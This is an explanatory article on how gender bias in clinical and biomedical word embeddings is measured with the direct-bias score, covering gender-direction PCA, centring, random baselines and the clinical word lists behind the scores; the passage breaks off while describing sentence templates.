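# Gender bias in clinical and biomedical word embeddings: how it is measured and whether it carries over to classifiers

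## What are clinical word embeddings, and in what sense can they be gender-biased?

A word embedding is a list of numbers, called a vector, that represents a word. A learning algorithm computes these vectors from a large body of text so that words with similar meanings get similar vectors. Researchers have long used embeddings to turn doctors' and nurses' free-text notes into numbers a classifier can process. One common task is phenotyping, which means deciding from a patient's notes whether the patient has a given condition, such as depression.

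The vectors also pick up unintended associations. Research from 2016 found that in vectors trained on news articles, female words lie closer to "nurse" and male words closer to "doctor". Sogancioglu and Kaya (2022) built on this finding in *The effects of gender bias in word embeddings on depression prediction*, asking whether words for depression also lie closer to words for one gender, and whether a depression classifier built on such vectors treats women and men differently.

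### From neighbouring words to vectors

In the 1950s, linguists noticed that words with similar meanings appear in similar contexts. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) illustrate this in their textbook *Speech and Language Processing* with the word "ongchoi". A reader who doesn't know the word, but reads that ongchoi is sautéed with garlic and served over rice, will guess that it is a leafy green like spinach.

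The simplest way to make a vector out of this observation is to count. For every occurrence of a word, look at the four words on either side and tally them. Here are some of the counts that Jurafsky and Martin give for Wikipedia:

| | near "pie" | near "data" | near "computer" |
|---|---|---|---|
| cherry | 442 | 8 | 2 |
| digital | 5 | 1,683 | 1,670 |
| information | 5 | 3,982 | 3,325 |

Each row is a vector with three entries. Cosine similarity measures how nearly two vectors point in the same direction. Multiply the matching entries, add up the products, and divide by the lengths of the two vectors:

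cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + a₃b₃) / (|a| × |b|)

The length |a| is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For "digital" and "information", the numerator is 12,254,481 and the lengths are about 2,371 and 5,188, which gives a cosine of 0.996. For "cherry" and "information", the cosine is 0.018. The counts for "information" are roughly twice those for "digital", which makes its vector longer, but dividing by the lengths removes the effect of this difference. A cosine of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at a right angle. Trained vectors, unlike counts, can have negative entries, so their cosines can be as low as −1.

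Count vectors for a full vocabulary have tens of thousands of entries, nearly all of them zero. The program word2vec, which Google released in 2013, produces short, dense vectors instead. It moves through the text word by word, adjusting each word's vector to better predict the words around it. Words that share neighbours receive similar adjustments and end up close together. On the word2vec project page, for example, the nearest word to "france" is "spain", with a cosine of 0.68. Differences between vectors can also reflect meaning. Subtracting the vector for "man" from that for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a result close to "queen". The step from male to female therefore has a roughly consistent direction, which gender-bias scores depend on.

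This procedure doesn't separate what a word means from the circumstances in which people write it. If a disease comes up mostly in text about women, its name will tend to appear near the same words as "she" and "her", and its vector will move towards theirs. The vector looks the same whether the reason is biology, the habits of the doctors who made the diagnoses, or which patients a hospital admitted.

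Word2vec is a static embedding, meaning it gives a word the same vector in every sentence. As Alsentzer, Murphy and colleagues (2019) point out in *Publicly Available Clinical BERT Embeddings*, a static vector has to cover every sense of a word, so "discharge" from a hospital and "discharge" from a wound have the same vector. A contextual embedding computes a new vector for each occurrence of a word from the sentence around it. The best-known example is BERT, a neural network from Google. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, trained it by hiding 15% of the word pieces in a text and making the network predict them from the context on both sides. Because a word in BERT has no single vector, anyone who wants to score the gender lean of "anxiety" must first put the word into a sentence, and the choice of sentence can affect the score.

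### Four embeddings and the text behind them

The Utrecht group around Sogancioglu, which did much of the clinical work on this question, compared four ready-made embeddings.

| Embedding | Type | Training text | Vector length |
|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec (Google News) | static | about 100 billion words of news | 300 |
| BioWordVec | static | PubMed abstracts and medical index terms; hospital notes in one version | 200 |
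| BERT (base) | contextual | 800 million words of books, 2.5 billion of English Wikipedia | 768 |
| Clinical-BERT | contextual | BERT's text, then about 2 million intensive-care notes | 768 |

The lengths of the vectors matter when comparing scores. Two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.07, positive or negative, when the vectors have 200 entries, and about 0.04 when they have 768. Real embeddings are not random, so this is only a rough guide, but a cosine of 0.05 in BioWordVec is hardly the same finding as a cosine of 0.05 in Clinical-BERT.

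The training text matters at least as much. Histoplasmosis is a type of mycosis, or fungal infection. The cosine between the vectors for "histoplasmosis" and "mycosis" is 0.353 in the Google News vectors and 0.706 in BioWordVec, according to Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) in *BioWordVec, improving biomedical word embeddings with subword information and MeSH*. They built BioWordVec with fastText, a relative of word2vec that assembles each word's vector from the vectors of its letter sequences. The vector for a rare term such as "deltaproteobacteria" can therefore use what was learned from "proteo" and "bacteria" in other words.

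The gender studies contradict one another about what text BioWordVec was trained on. Sogancioglu, Mijsters and colleagues (2021), in *Gender bias in (non)-contextual clinical word embeddings for stereotypical medical categories*, write that it was trained on the hospital notes in MIMIC-III, as Clinical-BERT was, and treat the two as comparable for that reason. Sogancioglu and Kaya, as well as Sogancioglu, Kaya and Salah (2023) in *The effects of gender bias in word embeddings on patient phenotyping*, give PubMed, the database of biomedical research papers, as the source.

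Zhang and colleagues trained the original *BioWordVec* on the titles and abstracts of 27.6 million PubMed articles and on sequences of terms from MeSH, the controlled vocabulary for indexing those articles. They used no hospital notes. The public data record is consistent with this: of the 2,324,849 words, 15,677 come from MeSH and the rest from PubMed. Its makers later released an extended version under the same name, also with 200 entries per word, which added the MIMIC-III hospital notes. Research abstracts dominate both versions, as the notes make up only about 11% of the extended version's text by the corpus counts in *BioSentVec* (Chen, Peng and Lu, 2018).

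All three gender studies cite that BioSentVec paper as their source for BioWordVec, but the paper is mainly about 700-entry vectors for whole sentences, which may be how the confusion began. The two later studies also link to the original version's repository, so they probably used vectors trained without clinical notes. Whichever version was used, the 2021 comparison does not isolate the difference between static and contextual embeddings, because the training text differs as well as the method.

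Alsentzer and colleagues built Clinical-BERT by taking an existing model, either BERT or BioBERT (a version of BERT with further training on PubMed), and continuing its training on MIMIC-III notes. Any gender associations it has may therefore come from Wikipedia and novels as well as from hospital notes. They released four variants, two of them trained further on discharge summaries only. The extra training helped on several medical tasks. On a test of whether one clinical statement follows from another, accuracy rose from 77.6% with BERT to 80.8% with the variant that started from it. *Hurtful Words* (2020), an earlier study of bias in clinical text, used a different clinical BERT, trained for that study because the existing ones were found inadequate. Sogancioglu, Kaya and Salah mistakenly attribute that study's result to Alsentzer's model, which matters when comparing findings that seem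 to disagree.

MIMIC-III is a public database of records from the intensive-care units of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between 2001 and 2012. In *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database*, Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2016) count about 46,500 patients, of whom 38,597 are adults and 7,870 are newborns. Sogancioglu, Mijsters and colleagues report that 44% of the patients are female. The adults have a median age of 66, and their most common primary diagnosis is coronary artery disease. Researchers get access after taking a course on protecting research participants and signing a data agreement. A successor, MIMIC-IV, covers about 364,627 people according to *M3*, a paper on querying it with language models, but most of the work on gender and embeddings uses the older database.

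Because these notes are about critically ill people, they usually mention depression or alcohol abuse as background to something more urgent, so they are a poor guide to how psychiatrists write. The same database also supplies both the training text of Clinical-BERT and the labelled notes on which the Utrecht group tested its classifiers, so the two may overlap. Alsentzer and colleagues did not try to exclude the notes used in their own tests from the training text, because they expected the effect to be negligible given the size of the database.

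### From a patient's note to a classifier

A classifier needs an input of fixed size, but notes vary in length. Sogancioglu, Kaya and Salah therefore averaged the word vectors in each note. They removed digits, punctuation and single characters, looked up or computed a vector for every remaining word, and took the mean. Each note, whatever its length, became one vector of 200, 300 or 768 numbers. They then rescaled each number using its mean and spread across the training notes and passed the result to a support vector machine, a standard type of classifier that fits a boundary between positive and negative examples.

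Averaging static vectors discards word order, so "depression, no anxiety" and "anxiety, no depression" come out identical. It also makes it easy to see how gender could affect a classifier. Suppose a note has 300 words, six of them "she". Changing each "she" to "he" moves the average by 6/300, or 2%, of the difference between the two words' vectors. Even this small shift can matter, because averages over hundreds of words differ little from one note to the next, and the rescaling magnifies small differences. If "depressed" leans towards the male side, every mention of it pushes the average the same way that "he" does. A classifier that learns to treat that direction as a sign of depression will then also treat "he" as some evidence of it. With BERT the effect of gender is harder to trace, because changing one pronoun also changes the vectors of the words around it.

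Few people would build a new clinical system this way in 2026, when large language models handle much of the processing of clinical text. Static embeddings are still used for simple matching tasks. *Mapping of Alzheimer's disease related data elements* (2024) used both the Google News vectors and BioWordVec to match data fields. Encoder models, such as BERT, have remained in wider use. In *Fine-Tune, Don't Prompt, Your Language Model to Identify Biased Language*, Landi, Alleva and colleagues (2026) classified passages from maternity notes as stigmatising, privileging or neutral. An encoder with 345 million parameters reached an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and completeness, with a maximum of 1) of 0.96 and beat much larger generative models, though its score fell by 44% on notes from another hospital. They fine-tuned their encoder, so training on the task changed the network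 itself. The Utrecht experiments keep the embedding fixed, so their results can be applied to fine-tuned systems only with caution.

### Three meanings of "bias"

Papers in this field use the word "bias" for at least three different things, sometimes within a page of each other.

In the narrowest sense, gender bias is a statistical association in which the vector for a word lies closer to female words than to male ones, or the reverse. This is embedding bias, also called intrinsic bias. The usual measure, the direct-bias score, averages the strength of such associations over a list of words. A high score does not by itself mean that the associations are wrong or harmful.

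"Bias" can also mean an association that contradicts medical fact. Sogancioglu, Mijsters and colleagues call an association "accurate" if it matches the real distribution of a disease and "conflicting" if it does not. For example, they cite 2021 forecasts for the United States of around 280,000 breast cancer cases in women and 2,000 in men, so a vector for "breast cancer" that leans female is accurate. Depression is harder to classify. In presenting their results, they count a male lean as conflicting because women are diagnosed more often. But in their background section, they argue that women's higher rates of mental-illness diagnosis reflect social and statistical distortion rather than true prevalence, and that a *female* lean would therefore be conflicting. Taken together, the two passages would make almost any lean conflicting. The distinction is useful, but it needs a trustworthy benchmark,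 and there may not be one for psychiatric conditions.

The bias that matters to patients is unfair treatment by a classifier, or classifier bias (extrinsic bias in the literature). A classifier might miss more true cases among women than among men, or change its answer when someone swaps the pronouns in a note. Embeddings with medically accurate gender associations can still lead to this bias. Sogancioglu, Mijsters and colleagues expect accurate associations to help a classifier, and on average they may. But Sogancioglu, Kaya and Salah require the same answer for two notes that differ only in gender terms, and by that standard even a true difference in prevalence can make a classifier unfair. For example, a man whose note describes every symptom of depression should not need more evidence than a woman because fewer men have the diagnosis.

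A gender association in the vectors does not necessarily lead to unequal treatment by a classifier that uses them. The classifier can learn to give the gendered part of its input no weight. It can also learn a gender difference from its own training notes, for example when most of the positive examples are men, and this may outweigh or reverse the embedding's effect. Whether a gender association measured in the embedding predicts unfair treatment by the classifier is therefore an empirical question. A reliable link would be very convenient, because scoring an embedding requires little more than a word list, while auditing a classifier requires labelled patient notes, which are scarce and hard to share.

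## How is a direct-bias score defined and calculated?

Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) introduced the direct-bias score in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, the study of news vectors that found "nurse" on the female side and "doctor" on the male side. The score needs a list of words that ought to be gender-neutral and a single direction in the vector space that stands for gender. It measures how closely the words line up with that direction on average, whichever way they point along it:

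DirectBias_c = (1/|N|) × Σ |cos(w, g)|^c

Here N is the word list, |N| is the number of words in it, w is each word's vector, and g is the gender direction. The bars around the cosine remove its sign, so a lean of 0.10 counts the same whether it is towards the female or the male side.

The exponent c sets how strict the measurement is. With c = 1, the value used for the clinical scores, the score is the average of the absolute cosines. With c = 0, a word counts as 0 if it is exactly perpendicular to g and as 1 otherwise. Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest c = 0 for cases such as college admissions, where even a slight preference by gender would be unacceptable. But trained vectors are noisy and almost none is exactly perpendicular to g, so c = 0 gives a score close to 1 for practically every embedding.

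N must contain only words that ought to be gender-neutral for the application, such as "nurse" but not "waitress" or "prostate cancer."

Bolukbasi and colleagues report a score of 0.08 with c = 1 for 327 occupation words in the Google News vectors. They take this as confirmation that many occupation words have a substantial component along the gender direction. The open-source Python toolkit Responsibly, which reimplements their method, gives 0.073 for the same vectors with its default word list. It is hard to tell from the number alone whether 0.08 is "substantial". A word with a cosine of 0.08 has 0.64% of its squared length along g, compared with 0.33% if its squared length were split evenly over 300 dimensions.

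### Finding the gender direction

The simplest gender direction is the difference between two word vectors, such as "she" minus "he". Bolukbasi and colleagues began with this pair because both words are frequent and have few other senses. Among occupations, "homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist" lay furthest towards "she", and "maestro", "skipper" and "protege" furthest towards "he". The researchers also asked American crowd workers to rate how stereotypically female or male each occupation was. The rank correlation between these ratings and the occupations' positions along the she–he direction was 0.51, so the positions only partly match people's stereotypes. The positions in the news vectors had a rank correlation of 0.81 with those in a second embedding, which a different algorithm (GloVe) had learned from web pages.

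A single pair is fragile, however. "Man" can mean a male person, people in general, an exclamation ("oh man!") or a verb ("man the station"), and its vector mixes all of these uses. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore combined ten defining pairs:

- she/he, her/his, herself/himself
- woman/man, girl/boy, female/male, gal/guy
- mother/father, daughter/son
- Mary/John

Crowd workers listed words that are female or male by definition, such as "waitress" and "menswear". Each gendered pair, such as herself/himself, was scored by how often these words lay closer to the pair's member of the same gender. Herself/himself and daughter/son each scored 93%, and Mary/John only 75%.

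If gender were a perfectly regular feature of language, all ten differences would be parallel and any one of them would do. They are not parallel, because the pairs carry different associations, some of the words have several senses, and finite text adds noise. To find the best compromise, Bolukbasi and colleagues used principal component analysis (PCA), a standard method that finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the next most important direction at a right angle to it, and so on. The calculation runs as follows:

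1. Scale every word vector to length 1.
2. For each pair, find the midpoint, for example (she + he)/2.
3. Subtract the midpoint from both words. If d is the difference she − he, this leaves +d/2 for "she" and −d/2 for "he". Ten pairs give twenty such vectors.
4. Run PCA on the twenty vectors. The first component is the unit vector g that makes the sum of (g · d)² over the ten pairs as large as possible.
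5. Keep this first component as the gender direction and discard the others.

Pairs whose members lie far apart have more influence because the sum in step 4 contains squares. Two unit vectors with a cosine of 0.8 have a squared difference of 0.4, and two with a cosine of 0.4 have a squared difference of 1.2. The second pair gets three times the weight, even if its members are further apart for reasons unrelated to gender.

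The share of the variation that the first component explains shows how well the pairs agree. If ten pairs gave unrelated directions in a 300-dimensional space, each component would explain roughly a tenth. In the Google News vectors, the first component explains more than half. *Attenuating Bias in Word Vectors* (2019) describes a related check on Wikipedia vectors. It projects the whole vocabulary onto the ten-dimensional space spanned by a set of gender differences, and the leading direction is almost twice as strong as the next.

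The agreement is sometimes weaker. In Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi (2026), *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?*, the first component explains about 48% of the variation, the first five nearly 80% and the first ten more than 93%. The Responsibly library stops with an error if the first component explains less than half of the variation, so this gender direction would narrowly fail its test.

Kresin and colleagues also removed the first component from every word vector and found that direct bias dropped to nearly zero in three static embeddings. They read this as evidence that direct bias is concentrated in one direction. But the score measures only the component along g, so removing g must bring the score to zero, whatever other gender associations remain.

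### Why the centring matters

Bolukbasi and colleagues describe the calculation in two ways. Their formal algorithm subtracts each pair's midpoint, as in step 3 above. Earlier in the paper, they say only that they took the ten difference vectors and computed the principal components. According to a comment in Responsibly's source code, the shorter description is a mistake, because the original program also centres each pair on its midpoint.

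The discrepancy matters because ordinary PCA first subtracts the mean of its input vectors. We can write each difference as d = s + e, where s is the step from male to female that all the pairs share and e is the part specific to one pair. The mean of the ten differences is s plus the average of the e's, so subtracting this mean from each difference removes s. PCA then finds the direction along which the e's vary most, which could be the contrast between pronouns and family words or between formal and informal language.

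Three made-up differences in two dimensions show how subtracting the mean can change the first component. Suppose the horizontal axis is gender and the differences are (1, 0.3), (1, 0) and (1, −0.3). Without mean subtraction, the sum of squares is 3 along the horizontal axis and 0.18 along the vertical one, so the first component is correctly horizontal. Subtracting the mean, (1, 0), leaves (0, 0.3), (0, 0) and (0, −0.3), so the first component becomes vertical, at a right angle to gender. A word that differs from neutral only in gender would then get a direct-bias score of 0.

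Midpoint centring avoids the problem. Each pair contributes +d/2 and −d/2, which already average to zero, so the software's mean subtraction changes nothing. Mirzaev, Schulte and colleagues (2019) also avoid it in *Considerations for the Interpretation of Bias Measures of Word Embeddings* by entering every difference in both orders, she − he and he − she. Kresin and colleagues enter each difference once and assume that the differences have a mean of zero, which, taken literally, would mean the pairs share no gender step. Their formula still finds the shared step because it uses the raw differences without subtracting their mean.

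The clinical papers describe two other procedures. Sogancioglu and Kaya report running PCA on the difference vectors of the ten pairs. This matches the short description in the 2016 paper, and they took their pairs from that paper's public code repository, so they may have run the original program, which centres each pair on its midpoint. If they instead gave the ten differences to a standard PCA routine, it subtracted the mean difference and so removed the gender step that the pairs share. They report that the first component was much larger than the others in all four embeddings, which suggests that the shared step survived but doesn't prove it. A tenth component clearly above zero in their list of component sizes would show that the mean was not subtracted, because ten vectors minus their own mean can vary in at most nine independent directions.

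In their 2021 study, Sogancioglu and colleagues describe running PCA for BioWordVec on the vectors of the gender words themselves, without taking differences within pairs or subtracting pair midpoints. PCA then finds the direction along which these twenty or so words vary most, which may not be gender. For example, "she" and "he" differ from "daughter" and "son" in grammar, meaning and frequency. If the two unit-length vectors of a pair have a cosine of 0.6, their midpoint has a squared length of 0.8, and each word's squared distance from it is only 0.2. Subtracting the mean removes the part of that 0.8 common to all the pairs, but what remains can easily outweigh the gender contrast.

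The direction calculated from the defining words could plausibly reflect word frequency instead of gender. In *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings*, Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2022) trained embeddings on Wikipedia, ran PCA on words of widely varying frequency, and found that the two leading components closely followed frequency. The defining words also vary greatly in frequency. In a Wikipedia count from the same research group, "she" occurs 3.5 million times and "girl" about 142,000 times.

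| Described in | Vectors that go into PCA | What subtracting the mean removes |
|---|---|---|
| Bolukbasi and colleagues (algorithm), Responsibly | each word minus the midpoint of its pair | nothing |
| Mirzaev and colleagues | differences in both orders | nothing |
| Sogancioglu and Kaya | differences, one per pair | the shared gender step |
| Sogancioglu and colleagues | the gender words themselves | what all the gender words have in common |

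Even with correct centring, the direct-bias score can be 0 for a biased word and 1 for a neutral one, as Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2024) prove in *Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings*. Their construction needs only two pairs, shown here with example numbers. The female words are at (−1, 2) and (−1, −2), and their male partners are at (1, −2) and (1, 2). In both pairs, the female word is on the left and the male word on the right, but the vertical gap is twice the horizontal gap, so PCA gives the vertical axis as g. A word that points straight to the right is closer to the male word in both pairs, yet its score is 0. A word that points straight up scores 1, although its average similarity to the female words equals its average similarity to the male words.

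The score of 0 is plainly wrong. The score of 1 is more debatable, because the upward word is neutral only on average. It leans strongly female when measured with the first pair and strongly male when measured with the second.

Something similar happens in real models. Schröder and colleagues found that, across 25 gender pairs in BERT, the individual differences had little in common. Two outlying pairs largely determined the first component, and leaving them out made it represent the other 23 better. Schröder and colleagues recommend checking how closely each pair's difference aligns with g before trusting the score. This check takes little computation and is especially useful for BERT and Clinical-BERT, where the sentences around the gender words can add further variation.

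### Absolute and signed scores

*Principal Component Analysis* (2018) points out that if g is a principal component, so is −g. Software may return either. Listing the pairs as she/he or he/she does not change the result, because the calculation squares the differences. The direct-bias score ignores signs, so it is the same for g and −g, but a signed projection, which keeps the plus or minus, changes sign if g is replaced by −g.

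Finding which gender a word leans towards therefore requires orienting g after the PCA. Responsibly does this by subtracting the vector of a known male word from that of a known female word, projecting the difference onto g, and reversing g if the result is negative. Each embedding needs its own check. Sogancioglu and Kaya label each direct-bias score F or M for the gender that the depression words lean towards, but they don't describe how they oriented g. If g were flipped in one of their four embeddings, an F for that embedding would become an M.

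Now take four words whose signed cosines are +0.10, −0.10, +0.02 and −0.02, with plus meaning female. The direct-bias score is (0.10 + 0.10 + 0.02 + 0.02)/4 = 0.06. The signed average is 0. Other lists can have the same direct-bias score and look quite different:

| Signed cosines of four words | c = 0 | c = 1 | c = 2 | Signed average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.10, −0.10, +0.02, −0.02 | 1 | 0.06 | 0.0052 | 0 |
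| +0.06, +0.06, +0.06, +0.06 | 1 | 0.06 | 0.0036 | +0.06 |
| +0.24, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.0144 | +0.06 |

A direct-bias score of 0.06 shows how large the gender components are on average, but not which gender the words lean towards, whether they lean the same way, or whether one word is responsible for the whole score. A signed average of 0 shows that the list has no net lean, though individual words may still be strongly gendered. The signed average is never larger in size than the direct-bias score, and the two are equal in size only when no two words lean in opposite directions. Reporting both therefore shows how one-sided a list is, and listing the individual cosines also shows each word's direction and how much it contributes to the score.

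Which score is more useful depends on the purpose. Schröder and colleagues hold that a set of words is biased if even one word in it is, even when the signed average is 0, because opposite biases that cancel on average can each do harm. In a classifier that averages all the word vectors in a note, however, some biases do cancel. If a note contains the +0.10 word and the −0.10 word equally often, their biases largely offset each other, but if it contains only one of them, nothing offsets that word's bias. Neither score captures this, because both count every word on the list once, however often it occurs in patients' notes. Bolukbasi and colleagues remark that weighting the words by frequency would be a natural extension.

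Clinical papers don't always distinguish signed scores from absolute ones. Sogancioglu and colleagues (2021) define direct bias with absolute values, so it can't be negative, but one of their tables lists signed projections for single diseases under the same name, including −0.11 for "depression". Readers can't compare these projections directly with the category averages elsewhere in that paper.

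A positive projection puts a word on the female side of g, but the word is not necessarily female in any ordinary sense. Bolukbasi and colleagues noticed that in the Google News vectors both "female" and "male" fall on the female side, with "female" further out. They speculated that phrases such as "male nurse" may be the reason. A word's position relative to other words is more informative than its position relative to zero.

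### What would random vectors score?

Absolute values cannot cancel, so even meaningless vectors get a direct-bias score above zero. Sogancioglu and colleagues write that the scores should equal 0 if there is no gender bias, but in practice this never happens. It is more useful to compare a score with the one that chance alone would produce. The clinical papers don't give this baseline, so the one here is a new calculation based on standard results about random vectors.

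*Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (Cai, Fan and Jiang, 2013) makes precise the idea that random vectors in high dimensions are almost always nearly at right angles. A random direction in d dimensions can be generated by drawing d independent numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The component of the resulting vector along any fixed direction g has the same distribution, and the vector's length is close to √d. The cosine with g is the component divided by the length, so it is approximately normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√d, as *Accumulated Random Distances in High Dimensions* (2020) also shows.

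The direct-bias score averages the absolute value of this cosine. For a standard normal number Z, the average absolute value is

E|Z| = 2 ∫₀^∞ z · e^(−z²/2)/√(2π) dz = 2/√(2π) = √(2/π) ≈ 0.80

Dividing by √d gives the expected score of random vectors:

E|cos(w, g)| ≈ √(2/(πd))

| Vector length d | Embeddings | Expected score of random vectors (own calculation) |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | BioWordVec | 0.056 |
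| 300 | word2vec (Google News) | 0.046 |
| 768 | BERT, Clinical-BERT | 0.029 |

The direct-bias score of 0.08 for occupations in the Google News vectors is about 1.7 times the score expected for random vectors. Bolukbasi and colleagues compared their PCA components with those of random vectors but did not do the same for the score.

Schröder and colleagues call the direct-bias score comparable across models, in the limited sense that its possible range is always 0 to 1. Typical scores within that range still depend on the length of the vectors. Mirzaev and colleagues showed this by training embeddings of different lengths on the same sample of 23,000 Wikipedia articles. As the vectors got longer, the direct-bias score of occupation words fell, and so did the average absolute cosine between random pairs of words. In their tests, vector length often changed the score more than the choice of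 text did, and sometimes changed which of two texts appeared more biased. The ranking of occupations within an embedding was fairly stable once the vectors had at least 128 entries. Mirzaev and colleagues conclude that the score probably falls because of how cosines behave in high dimensions, so longer vectors would reduce it without removing any bias.

*Evaluating the Underlying Gender Bias in Contextualized Word Embeddings* (Basta, Costa-jussà and Casas, 2019) found a direct-bias score of 0.03 for occupations in ELMo, an early contextual model, compared it with the 0.08 for word2vec, and concluded that ELMo has a smaller gender component. But ELMo's standard vectors have 1,024 entries, and random vectors of that size would score about 0.025. ELMo's score is therefore about 1.2 times the random value for its vector size, while word2vec's is about 1.7 times the value for its own. ELMo still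 scores lower by this measure, but the difference is much smaller than the raw scores suggest. The 2021 clinical study cites this result to support its own finding that Clinical-BERT, with 768 dimensions, scores lower than BioWordVec, with 200.

Direct-bias scores also vary more by chance when the word list is short. For random vectors in d dimensions, the absolute cosine of a single word has a standard deviation of about 0.60/√d, and averaging over n independent words divides this by √n. The score's standard deviation is therefore only about 0.002 with 327 words and 300 dimensions, but 0.011 with 15 words and 200 dimensions. In the second case, random lists would typically score between 0.034 and 0.078, so a dictionary of 15 diseases would have to score above 0.078 to stand out from chance.

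All of these figures are based on the assumption that vectors point evenly in every direction, but in real embeddings they do not. Valentini and colleagues found that frequent words have higher cosines with one another than other words do, even in embeddings trained on a copy of Wikipedia with all its words randomly shuffled. Shuffling removes any meaningful pattern in which words appear together, so only frequency can explain the higher cosines.

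Word frequency can also distort gender scores. *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics* (Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues, 2023) scores each word by its average cosine similarity with female words minus its average with male words. With a single pair of gendered words and unit-length vectors, this equals the word's signed projection onto the pair's difference, up to a constant factor. Frequent words leaned male on average even in shuffled text, probably because the vectors partly encode word frequency and "he" occurs more than three times as often as "she" in Wikipedia.

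In the 2022 experiments, the group deleted sentences containing "he" until the word was rare. With fastText, the method behind BioWordVec, every word then leaned female on average, regardless of its meaning. An absolute score would count this vocabulary-wide shift as bias in any list of words.

A fair baseline therefore comes from scoring many lists of random words from the same embedding with the same g. Each list is as long as the target dictionary and contains words of similar frequency. For a contextual embedding, the random words go into the same sentences as the target words. If the dictionary scores higher than nearly all of the random lists, its words have an unusually large gender component for that embedding. The signed average needs the same comparison, because the average word's gender component may not be zero.

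## How do word lists and sentence templates shape the score?

Every direct-bias score depends on two word lists: the defining pairs and the target dictionary of words to score. For BERT and Clinical-BERT, researchers also have to choose the sentences in which the words appear.

### The clinical dictionaries

Sogancioglu and colleagues collected three target dictionaries from the web for their 2021 study, and the two later Utrecht studies used a list of depression symptoms made by nursing researchers.

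| Dictionary | Terms | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Mental disorders | 221 | web list, credited to the psychiatric manual DSM-5 |
| Personality traits | 639 (236 positive, 111 neutral, 292 negative) | web page titled "638 Primary Personality Traits" |
| Sexually transmitted diseases | 15 | US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention |
| Depressed mood | 108, or 718 in the expanded version | Koleck and colleagues |

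The word lists taken from the web have some problems. The stated total is 15 sexually transmitted diseases, but the breakdown into 8 bacterial, 1 fungal, 6 viral and 3 parasitic diseases adds up to 18. The list includes scabies and candidiasis (a yeast infection), which people often get without sexual contact. The reference for the personality traits gives the web address of the page on sexually transmitted diseases.

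A more serious problem is that some of the terms are not gender-neutral, although Bolukbasi and colleagues wanted only words that ought to be neutral by definition. The highest-scoring mental disorder in BioWordVec was dyspareunia, or pain during intercourse. The DSM-5 dropped it as a separate diagnosis in 2013 and merged it into one that applies only to women, so the list probably mixes editions of the manual. The highest-scoring sexually transmitted disease was HPV, the virus that causes most cervical cancer. Terms like these raise the score for sound anatomical reasons, but a reader can't see this from the average alone.

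All three lists use the names found in reference books, which hospital notes often don't use. A doctor may write "EtOH" for alcohol, or record a drug and leave the diagnosis implied, and such lists miss both.

The depression list is closer to clinical language. Koleck, Tatonetti and colleagues (2021) describe how they made it in *Identifying Symptom Information in Clinical Notes Using Natural Language Processing*. They wanted software that could find five symptoms, including depressed mood, in patient notes. They began with 108 synonyms from the Unified Medical Language System, a large compendium of medical vocabularies. The nurse scientists who reviewed these terms specialised in heart disease, cancer, diabetes and chronic lung disease, not psychiatry.

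The team then trained word2vec on about 5.5 million notes from one New York medical centre and, separately, on 94,017 PubMed abstracts. For each synonym, the software listed 50 words or phrases with similar vectors. Two reviewers accepted or rejected them, fed the accepted ones back in, and repeated this until they found no new terms. This added 610 terms, 494 of which both reviewers had picked independently.

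The list was meant to capture a mood, and Koleck and colleagues counted a match as an error when "depression" was used as a diagnosis. The 108 original terms include "sad" and "hopeless", but also "lethargic", "torpid" and "stuporous", which often describe a patient's level of consciousness in an intensive-care unit. The list has no terms for antidepressants, suicide or self-harm, though all of these counted as depression in the labelled notes the Utrecht group used to test its classifiers.

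It isn't clear which version of the list Sogancioglu and Kaya scored. They give "depressed", "anxiety" and "falling asleep" as examples, but the last two are not among the 108 terms for depressed mood. Both may come from the expanded list, or "falling asleep" may come from the separate list for disturbed sleep, which includes "difficulty falling asleep". The length of the list matters because chance affects the average of a shorter list more.

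Even 718 terms would not give 718 independent measurements. The original list has separate entries for "feeling sad", "feeling sad or blue" and "I feel sad or blue". The expansion increases this overlap because it drew its new terms from those whose word2vec vectors were close to the vectors of terms already on the list.

Sogancioglu, Kaya and Salah found no comparable expert-made list for alcohol abuse, substance abuse or other psychiatric disorders, so they have embedding scores for only one of the four conditions their classifiers were trained to detect.

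### Phrases and missing words

A static embedding such as BioWordVec has vectors for single words, but most names of disorders are phrases. In the 2021 study, Sogancioglu and colleagues averaged the vectors of the words in a phrase. For two vectors a and b of length 1, the cosine of their average with the gender direction g is

cos(a + b, g) = (cos(a, g) + cos(b, g)) / √(2 + 2 cos(a, b))

Suppose "bipolar" has a cosine of +0.10 with g, "disorder" has −0.08, and the two words have a cosine of 0.4 with each other. "Bipolar disorder" then scores 0.02/1.67, or about 0.01, so almost none of the female lean of "bipolar" remains. If the first word were instead neutral and equally close to "disorder", the phrase would score about −0.05 because of "disorder" alone. In a dictionary of 221 mental disorders, the same word can appear in dozens of entries, so the average may depend more on "disorder" than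 on the words that distinguish one illness from another.

Averaging also loses the meaning of some phrases. "No hope for the future" is on the depressed-mood list, but the average of its five word vectors includes "hope" and "future" and barely reflects the "no". Koleck's software avoided this by joining frequent expressions of up to four words and learning one vector for each. The Google News embedding also has vectors for some phrases, but the Utrecht papers don't report whether they used them.

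Embeddings also differ in which words they cover. Koleck's expanded vocabularies contain misspellings and abbreviations, many of which the Google News vectors are unlikely to have. BioWordVec can build a vector for an unseen word from its letter sequences, and BERT splits the word into known pieces. The same word list can therefore produce scores based on different words in each embedding. Studies of general English usually drop missing words. The clinical papers don't report how many terms they dropped, if any.

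### What a template adds

For BERT and Clinical-BERT, the Utrecht group wrote template sentences and inserted each term in turn. For depression, the template was "X is a synonym of depression." The 2021 study used a different one for each category:

- For mental disorders, the sentence opened with "X is a type of mental health disorder" and added that X appears among the ICD-9-CM codes, which hospitals use for billing.
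- For sexually transmitted diseases, the same sentence with the disease category changed.
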